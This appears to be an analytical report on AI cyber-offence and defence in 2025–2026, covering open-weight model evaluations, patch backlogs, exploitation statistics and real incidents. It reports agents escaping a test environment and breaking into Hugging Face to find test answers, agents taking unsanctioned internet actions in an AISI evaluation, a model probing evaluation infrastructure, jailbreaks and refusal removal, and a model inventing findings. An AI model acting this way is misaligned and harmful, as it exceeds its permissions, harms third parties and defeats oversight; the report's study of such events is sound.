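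Some critics doubt CAISI's motives more than its methods. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation which found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and were far easier to hijack. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented it as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified open-weight models, called the report a political attack disguised as science and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI had not claimed to find any, but Hartford had reason to be suspicious of a technical report that the commerce secretary was using to promote American AI.

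CAISI's later work partly answers him. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to the model itself, not to Z.ai's online service. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported results in the model's favour, including that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. The K3 assessment is less open, because it doesn't name the American models it compares with the Chinese one, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

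### What release adds, question by question

The number of months by which open-weight models trail indicates when an ability becomes freely available, but not whether its release adds any risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed six questions for anyone who claims that a release does add risk. It found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models in most areas. The evaluations of 2026 answer some of the six questions better than others.

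1. **What is the threat?** An analyst should name the misuse and who would carry it out. The institutes are fairly specific about the first part, such as taking over a small company network from a foothold inside it. They don't specify the attacker, and a bored teenager, a ransomware gang and an intelligence agency would each gain something different from the same model.

2. **How much of this risk exists already?** Here one needs to know how often people carry out such attacks without open models, and how easily. None of these evaluations includes a person working with ordinary hacking tools for comparison. AISI's figure of 20 hours for a human expert on The Last Ones comes closest, but it is an estimate.

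3. **What defences exist already?** The older ranges had hardly any. AISI's newer ones have antivirus software and hardened settings, which answers part of the question, but no staff who respond to alarms.

4. **How much does the open model add to what people could do without it?** This is the heart of the framework, and the headline comparisons address it badly. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, which is the right way to find out who is ahead. But an attacker choosing between a downloaded model and a public subscription faces a different comparison, because the subscription comes with filters.

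5. **How easily can defenders deal with the new risk?** AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can get ready. Nobody in these evaluations measured how much defenders do with four months.

6. **What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?** The institutes do well here. They publish margins of error, list what their ranges leave out and say when a rating depends on a single benchmark. The step they leave to the reader is the assumption that people will use the ability once they have it.

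Other tests help with the fourth question. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's filters on, the filters stopped every attempt by GPT-5.5 to build an exploit from an ordinary prompt. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks as a normal user would, and it never refused, though it refused most of a separate set of openly malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on protected Claude models. An open release therefore adds nearly everything the model can do for someone who can't get round a closed model's filters, but less for a skilled attacker who can, or who could have managed without AI.

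Cost and equipment also affect who gains. Even at half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent servers or use a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing. The price of an attack is unlikely to stop anyone. Martin puts it at about $42 for each successful attack by K3.1 Pro. If that excludes failed runs, and they cost about the same as successful ones, each success would cost about $140 at a rate of three successes in ten.

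The answer also changes if the comparison is with open models that people already have. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the test where K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, so someone who already had the DeepSeek model would gain little from Moonshot's. This comparison is fair for any single release, but it is a poor rule for everyone to follow, because each company can nearly always call its own addition small while the total becomes large after a few releases. The best open score on ExploitBench rose from 24% in June to 32% in July and 54% in August (the last figure is Z.ai's own).

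According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, noted that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used, because people who run a model on their own machines leave no account for its developer to inspect.

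### The industry letter and the case for waiting

The letter that Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed appeared one day after the assessment of K3, amid speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models. As Chow describes it, the companies called for American leadership in a field that China dominates. They warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Supporters of open models also point out that these models cost less to use and let organisations keep their data on their own servers. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said she thought the clearest argument for openness was that it prevents a few companies from concentrating power.

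The test results support part of the letter. The strongest open models in every evaluation here are Chinese, and an American ban on publishing weights would not remove any copies of GLM-5.3. A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey it. The results don't support the idea that a stronger American open model would be harmless, and the letter's warning about competition doesn't address that risk.

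The main reply is that nobody can undo a release. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same fact and argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain. A licence doesn't restore the developer's control. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but exempts anyone who uses the model only internally.

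Few of a company's safeguards remain in place once a model's weights are published, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 illustrates. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and they are often easy to remove. Anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring.

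"Premature" is a stronger objection to releasing an open-weight model than to restricting one, because a release cannot be undone. A government can lift an early restriction a few months later, although some people will have gone without the model in the meantime. The objection is weak when a model only matches one already in circulation, since waiting would protect nobody. It is strongest for the first open model to reach a new level, and it was much stronger for GLM-5.3 in August than for K3.1 Pro in November.

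The next such level is probably the one GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached on Zero Energy. Britain's NCSC expects open models to match today's closed frontier in 2027. If they trail by four to seven months, counted from AISI's report at the start of December, they would do so between April and July. If the current pattern holds, the company that decides to publish such a model will be Chinese. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, but these are still a draft, and it isn't clear whether they would apply to weights that a company gives away.

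## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins on Zero Energy show that a model can break into a hardened network. They don't show that real networks have become less safe, because the people who run those networks can use similar models to find and fix flaws. Suppose a new model doubles the number of flaws that anyone can find in a program. Its score on an attack test would be the same whatever the program's developers did with it, but attackers would end up worse off than before if the developers ran it before each release and fixed what it found, and better off if the developers ignored its reports.

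Who gains more therefore depends on who adopts the tools and how soon, how fast people fix flaws and install the fixes, and how many known flaws attackers use. There is evidence from 2026 on each of these, though some of the most quoted figures are easy to misread.

### Why defenders might gain more

Saxe argues for wide access partly on the grounds that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI models. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. He adds that attackers have been slow to change their habits. AI tools that help trick people into giving up passwords have been widely available for a few years but, by his account, haven't revolutionised attackers' operations.

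There is some evidence that computing power matters. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. AI agents working separately used 6.5 million tokens and found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information used 27 million and found 266. The second group found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times as many tokens. Some of that gain came from sharing information rather than using more tokens, but a software company can afford to do both across all its code.

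The advantage may be shrinking, though. Johnson also reports that cheaper models can now handle long hacking tasks that they would have lost track of six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that people can run these models for longer because they cost less, and that the models sometimes outperform a frontier model as a result. This helps both small companies and criminal gangs with limited budgets.

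Saxe argues that attackers usually don't need new flaws. He says they get into most networks through weaknesses such as administrators' login pages open to the internet, logins without two-factor authentication, accounts with too many permissions and old software with known flaws. Defenders could use AI to fix many of these weaknesses. If he is right, a model's skill at finding zero-days matters less to the ordinary victim than the press suggests, whether attackers or defenders have the model.

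### Why attackers might gain more

The main reply to Saxe is that the total number of defenders is misleading. Only a few people know a given program well enough to judge a report about it and repair the flaw safely, and a million security staff elsewhere can't do this for them. Early access also helps defenders mainly with new code, but attackers can read open-source code as soon as it is public, and old software is already running on other people's machines.

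After developers fix a flaw, everyone who uses the program has to install the patch, and an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. Suppose each of a company's 500 machines has a 1% chance of lacking the patch, independently of the others. The chance that at least one machine lacks it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the company cuts each machine's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one lacks the patch is still about 39%.

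One unpatched machine gives an attacker a way in, but the attacker still has to get from there to something valuable. The odds can favour the defender at that stage, since the defender may need to notice only one of the attacker's steps. A company that patches imperfectly but watches its network well may therefore be safer than the calculation suggests.

AI could also speed up repairs, but progress there has been less clear. Shostack + Friends Blog argued that if language models can be trusted to develop software, they should also be writing working patches, and that they weren't. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that Anthropic's free scanner now sends proposed fixes with its reports. Someone still has to check that each fix removes the vulnerability without breaking anything else.

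### Attackers first, defenders later

Carlini and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, once developers use models to repair code before releasing it, but they think attackers could lead at first if AI companies release such models carelessly. Google, which sells security services, took a similar position a week later. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expected code to become harder to exploit than ever after "a critical window of risk".

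This is a sensible forecast, but it is hard to prove wrong, because a surge in attacks could be taken as the dangerous period and the lack of one as proof that careful release worked. It would be easier to test if either company had said how long the period should last or how many extra attacks to expect. Until then, one can at best check whether repairs are keeping up and whether attackers are using more flaws.

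### How fast people fix what AI finds

VulnCheck's November review of Project Glasswing gives the bleakest account of repairs. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, and wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had received another 4,866 findings that the ledger didn't mark as fixed, and that 193 more had not yet reached them.

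Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure for the same date, 629 patched findings. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck used the ledger's "fixed" label, which covers only 217 of them. The difference matters most for the claim that repairs have stalled. Garrity had noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings in September, so by that measure maintainers had fixed about 208 more in two months, not 15.

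The dashboard's figures still show reports arriving much faster than repairs. Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, so we can compare them with Anthropic's from November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even as the share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled. Over those months, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week, while maintainers released about 23 fixes a week. At that rate, clearing the existing backlog alone would take almost four years.

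It probably won't take that long, because not all 4,458 reports in the backlog describe dangerous vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent many of them without an outside check, and curl's maintainers decided that many of the reports they received weren't vulnerabilities. More than half of the reports also entered the ledger after VulnCheck's September count, which means many maintainers had only had a few weeks to deal with them.

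Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared. It had already answered part of the criticism on its dashboard, where it calls patches "a lagging indicator of progress" because they take a long time to create. In October, Anthropic also said that its own capacity to check findings was holding it back. Both explanations are fair, but in giving them Anthropic concedes the critics' main point that finding flaws faster doesn't make software safer until people can check and patch them.

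According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for severe flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline may lead some maintainers to fix flaws sooner, but if a maintainer can't meet it, attackers could learn of the flaw before a fix exists.

Large companies seem to be coping much better. Cisco Talos, a security research group at the network company Cisco, counted 1,415 vulnerabilities covered by Microsoft's October release. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that the September release covered 975 and that the average before June was about 100 a month. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than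 before. These companies pay the people who know the code and can tell them to drop other work, while a volunteer with the same model can't simply drop a day job.

A Microsoft patch protects only the customers who install it. *Infosecurity* reported in October that, according to the ratings firm Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now recommends patching the most urgent ones within three days. If Moody's estimate is roughly right, attackers may gain more from delays in installing patches than from delays in writing them.

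### How many flaws attackers use

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that more than 100,000 new CVEs had been published that year. The usual reassurance is that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them. That share comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which compares the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly confirmed as exploited between January and June with the number of CVEs published in the same months.

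A steady share of flaws used by attackers is not good news when the total is growing, because the number they use grows too. At 1.4%, attackers would use 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploited was falling. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%.

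If 100,000 CVEs were published in 2026 and the share that attackers start using stayed at 1.4%, they would start using roughly 1,400 flaws that year, 58% more than the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) recorded for 2025. If the second half of the year repeated the first, the total would be roughly 990, a rise of 12%. Other counts suggest a total closer to the lower figure. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, listed 674 new exploited flaws in the first eight months, a pace of about 1,000 a year. Hinton cites Talos's figures showing that published flaws rose by 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's catalogue rose by 37%.

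The share of CVEs that are exploited is a poor measure in any case, because recording more harmless flaws lowers it without making anyone safer. The total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which is why Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some issuers have been clearing backlogs.

It is also too early to judge the surge. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of 2026, so more than 42,000 of the 100,000 appeared in the eleven weeks before Abdullahi's article. In VulnCheck's data, the median exploited flaw went from publication to confirmed exploitation in 80 days, which is also about eleven weeks. Attackers could eventually exploit many of the autumn's flaws, and the November figures would not show it. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from Talos's finding that attackers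 had exploited only one of Microsoft's October flaws when Microsoft released the fixes.

The evidence on how quickly flaws are exploited is mixed. The median delay before exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which suggests that attackers are getting faster or that researchers are spotting them sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, hardly more than in earlier years, so the drop in the median must come mostly from flaws exploited later than that.

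VulnCheck's figures are the best evidence in the record for Saxe's side. Attackers exploited about 116 of the 495 flaws (23%) on or before the day of publication, compared with about 128 per half-year in 2025 (29% of that year's 884). If attackers were using AI to find new flaws before defenders did, these numbers should have risen. But the figures can't include flaws that attackers are still using in secret.

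More than half of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 dated from earlier years. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws that year, and CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025. Most of the older flaws had probably had a patch for some time.

VulnCheck also cites low exploitation rates to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Attackers had used only 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to the company, and 14 (1.3%) of a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with AI. These numbers show that a flaw isn't especially dangerous just because AI found it. They are weaker evidence about the risk from the models, because defenders found these flaws and mostly reported them in private. If giving defenders a head start works, attackers should rarely use such flaws. Garrity himself concludes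 that giving defenders access to better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it gains when customers stop worrying about the rest, but its counts are the most detailed available.

The evidence so far is consistent with a small gain for attackers in the number of flaws they use and a much larger gain for defenders in the number they find. Finding more flaws makes software safer only if they are repaired, and well-staffed companies are increasingly ahead of everyone else in repairing them. Talos expects the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the backlog of unrepaired flaws is temporary, but it could last for years in projects with one or two maintainers.

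### How testers measure defence

Counts of flaws measure defensive skill only indirectly, and there are few direct tests. Epoch AI's cyber index has about fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI describes only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, as explicitly focused on defence.

In CTI-REALM, the model receives threat intelligence reports, which describe how attackers have behaved, and turns them into detection rules, which search the activity logs of computers and cloud services for signs of the same behaviour. The benchmark applies the rules to logs and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well they work.

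Writing detection rules is real defensive work, and it bears on whether anyone would notice an attacker, which the attack ranges leave open. But it is only part of a defender's job, because someone still has to investigate each alert, remove the attacker and repair the damage. The model also starts from a report of past attacks, so a good score is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack.

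Epoch AI combines CTI-REALM's scores with those of the attack benchmarks in a single index. This is reasonable if both kinds of skill depend on one general ability, as Anthropic believes, but the index can't show whether models are improving faster at defence or at attack.

The British government's field trial of June 2026 came closer to showing what defenders gain in practice. UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan the government's own public code. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. The organisers gave teams access to the models and let them build their own tools:

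- One team passed each project through six AI stages, each of which challenged the conclusions of the one before. A person then checked every line of the result.
- Another ran ordinary scanning tools first and had a model follow up their leads, work out whether separate weaknesses could combine into an attack, and confirm which were real.
- A third wrote reusable instructions from an earlier audit of hundreds of services, so that different people could run the same checks in the same way.

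In a month, the teams spent £13,000 on tokens and produced 407 findings, at about £32 each. Some were critical, including weaknesses that could have let outsiders get past a login, see private data or run their own code. Some were already known, and other protections covered them. Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The repairs are the most encouraging part of the trial. Government departments own the code, employ people to maintain it and already have a process for urgent patches, so a serious finding led to a fix within the trial. Many open-source projects have none of these advantages. The organisers still listed "Finding isn't the same as fixing" among their lessons, and warned that poor filtering moves the burden onto already stretched security teams.

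The trial can't show how much the models added. No group searched the same code without AI, and the published account omits how many findings were new, how many were critical and how many false alarms people had to discard. The £13,000 excludes staff time, which may well have cost more. Because the trial wasn't an experiment, it is also only weak support for the organisers' view that the choice of model matters less than how people use it.

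The code was public, so attackers could have scanned it too, and many criminal groups could afford the £13,000 price. Defenders had no early access and appear to have been first simply because they looked. The next phase will extend to private code, where defenders should have a clearer advantage.

Tests of defence are rarer than tests of attack, partly because success is harder to define. A program can check whether a model has retrieved a flag, but to score a patch, testers have to show that the flaw is gone and that the software still works for all its users. To score detection, they need logs of ordinary activity to measure false alarms, because a rule that treated everything as an attack would catch every real one. Companies have such logs but seldom want to share them, and testers' simulated networks usually have no real users to generate them.

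Developers and governments mostly fund cyber evaluations to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release. The thresholds they use, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, describe attacks, and no company has to hold a model back because it is good at writing patches. As a result, people deciding on access have detailed measurements of what a model could do for an attacker, but their evidence of the benefit to defenders is limited to one benchmark, a month-long trial and the companies' own accounts.

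## What real incidents prove

Unlike most tests, a real attack involves a target that wasn't built for testing and defenders who can respond. But outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed, and they rely on the account of whoever chose to report the attack. The best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in how much outsiders could check.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025, seven months before it announced Mythos Preview. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It banned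 the accounts and notified the authorities and some of those affected.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The 80 to 90% figure covers only the work of carrying out an attack. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this preparation was the hardest part of the whole system. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without that system, but he did not call it fully automatic. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

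The number of victims is also easy to get wrong. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches at 30 or more organisations, when Anthropic had reported about 30 targets. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, or three to five break-ins. Nobody has said how often such groups succeed against similar targets without AI, so it is hard to tell whether this rate is high or low.

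Security researchers complained mainly that they could not verify the report. Threat reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that help other organisations look for the same attacker, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who writes as djnn listed other omissions, including which tools the group had used and what it had stolen. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with an October report from the security firm Volexity, which also concluded that a China-linked group was using language models but did publish indicators.

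Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint that the report gave defenders nothing to act on, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the report is right.

The link to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with known Chinese groups, the choice of targets and the operators' office hours, but said he couldn't disclose everything. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. A Chinese spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, now lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the entry's summary closely follows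 Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. LeCun, then still at Meta, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic may well have had such a motive, but it also told customers in the report that spies had used its product to break into government agencies, which a company would be unlikely to invent.

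Others doubted that the models could do what Anthropic described. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Researchers also said that AI agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help. That view was reasonable in November 2025, but Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones made it outdated within five months.

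Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. Her objection is about uplift and still stands. The main public answer is Klein's estimate of ten people.

Anthropic could examine the accounts, so it was in a good position to know what the group had asked Claude to do. It knew less about everything else, and acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. The report is therefore fairly good evidence that a 2025 model did much of the hands-on work in real break-ins, but poor evidence of how much difference the model made.

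### Eighty per cent of ransomware

Another widely repeated claim from 2025 had much less evidence behind it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In these attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk.

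The paper counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Its table lists the number of attacks by each of eight ransomware gangs, and these add up to exactly 2,272. So the paper labelled eight gangs as users of AI and then counted every attack they made, whether or not anyone had seen AI used in it.

Relabelling a single gang, LockBit, which carried out 815 of the attacks, lowers the share from 81% to 52%. For LockBit and three other gangs, the table cites a CISA advisory as its source. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. Relabelling all four gangs lowers the share to 20%, or 565 attacks.

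Beaumont, who monitors many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He noted that it even described Emotet, malware that had not existed for years, as AI-driven. By 31 October 2025 MIT had taken the paper offline, and a note in its place said it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper mainly argued that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. Such a measure is needed, but the 80% figure had already circulated for months, and Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, had described it as based on "comprehensive, real-world data".

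The paper's failure doesn't rule out that the gangs were using AI. Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but an investigator often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email or a script. Volexity said that no single piece of evidence can settle whether attackers used AI, and it relied partly on the attackers' "nonsensical decisions". If investigators recognise AI use by such mistakes, they will tend to miss the attackers who use it well.

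Gooding also compared the paper with two broader surveys from 2025, one by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the other Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Both reported that criminals were using AI to write phishing messages, but neither found evidence that AI was driving ransomware on anything like the scale the paper had claimed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the infrastructure that runs its live service. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had a log of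 more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model internally on ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Models in other tests had cheated by searching the web for solutions, but these attacked another company.

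Hugging Face published its account before it knew who the attacker was (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), so it could not have fitted its story to OpenAI's. The two companies' records also matched on some of the credentials involved. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them.

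Outsiders checked parts of OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

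Hugging Face could confirm what the agents did in its own systems, but not what had happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI did not say until August that the unreleased model, a research prototype, had primarily driven the incident. Willison inferred from a later OpenAI video that the prototype had been in training, although the company's first statement had described an evaluation.

The intrusion shows that AI agents could break into a real company's live systems without anyone directing them. OpenAI said the agents did this without access to the source code, and concluded that the abilities measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings".

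The Hugging Face intrusion also provides evidence about detection, which the cyber ranges mostly leave out. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through alerts, detected the intrusion and the company stopped it, but by then the agents had been active over a weekend and had reached several internal systems. Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not always done so before. The incident fits the NCSC's view that such attacks are probably detectable, but it also shows that detection can come late.

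It is much less clear how much GPT-5.6 Sol could have done by itself. The prototype carried out most of the intrusion, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents coordinating over several days. Sol later failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so the intrusion doesn't prove that Sol alone could take over a hardened network.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, object to news reports that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models followed their instructions, and they blame the people who reduced the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. Their account of who was responsible is fair, but poor isolation at OpenAI explains only how the agents got out, not how they were able to break into another company.

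Woodward and Rogoyski also write that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, and that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Their description fits the 2025 espionage campaign better than the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the OpenAI models used at least three zero-days, by Epoch AI's count.

### Whether the tests had predicted it

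Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's admission, argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Irregular's two main tests had already shown frontier models exploiting real software or taking over simulated networks. Irregular had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found zero-days in widely used products. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the same author on abstatisticalconsulting, added that the attack did not require a jump beyond what Sol and Mythos 5 could already do.

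Testers had measured these abilities before anyone knew about the attack, so the argument that it was predictable doesn't rest only on hindsight, though Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to foresee. The later news about the prototype doesn't weaken the argument much, because a model more capable than Sol should be able to do at least what Sol could.

The benchmarks did not predict that a model would attack an outside company to cheat. Epoch AI reasonably treats this as a separate question from ability, since a capture-the-flag score doesn't measure what a model will do without permission. There had been a warning, though, when AISI described a model that tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure after it was accidentally given an impossible task.

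A single intrusion confirms that a skill seen in tests can work against a real company, but it can't show how well test scores predict real success rates. A model that succeeds in six out of ten runs on a cyber range might succeed far less often, or more often, against real companies.

### An open-weight model in the defence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack material and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no sensitive data left its systems.

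This is a concrete example of Saxe's complaint that restrictions on closed models hinder defenders. It also shows that an open-weight model several months behind the frontier can be useful against a stronger attacker, at least for working out what the attacker did. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and recommended that defenders vet a suitable model and have it ready before an attack.

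Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and its business benefits when people use open models. It also has more expertise and computing power than most victims. Vetted access to closed models might have solved the same problem, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

The attack itself came from closed models whose developer had reduced their refusals, so it required no downloaded model or jailbreak. It therefore isn't evidence about the danger of open releases.

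### AISI's testing incident

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, AISI discovered an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total by AISI's count.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
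| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For this incident, unlike the others, we know the total number of runs in which something could have gone wrong. Something did go wrong in about 8% of them, and if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. But AISI traced most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

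The 8% measures how often the agents went beyond their task, not how capable they are of attacks. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, and it cautioned that it could not say how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions. Outside scrutiny would help because AISI is reporting on its own conduct, and it said it was arranging an independent review by METR.

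### Denominators, controls and repeat trials

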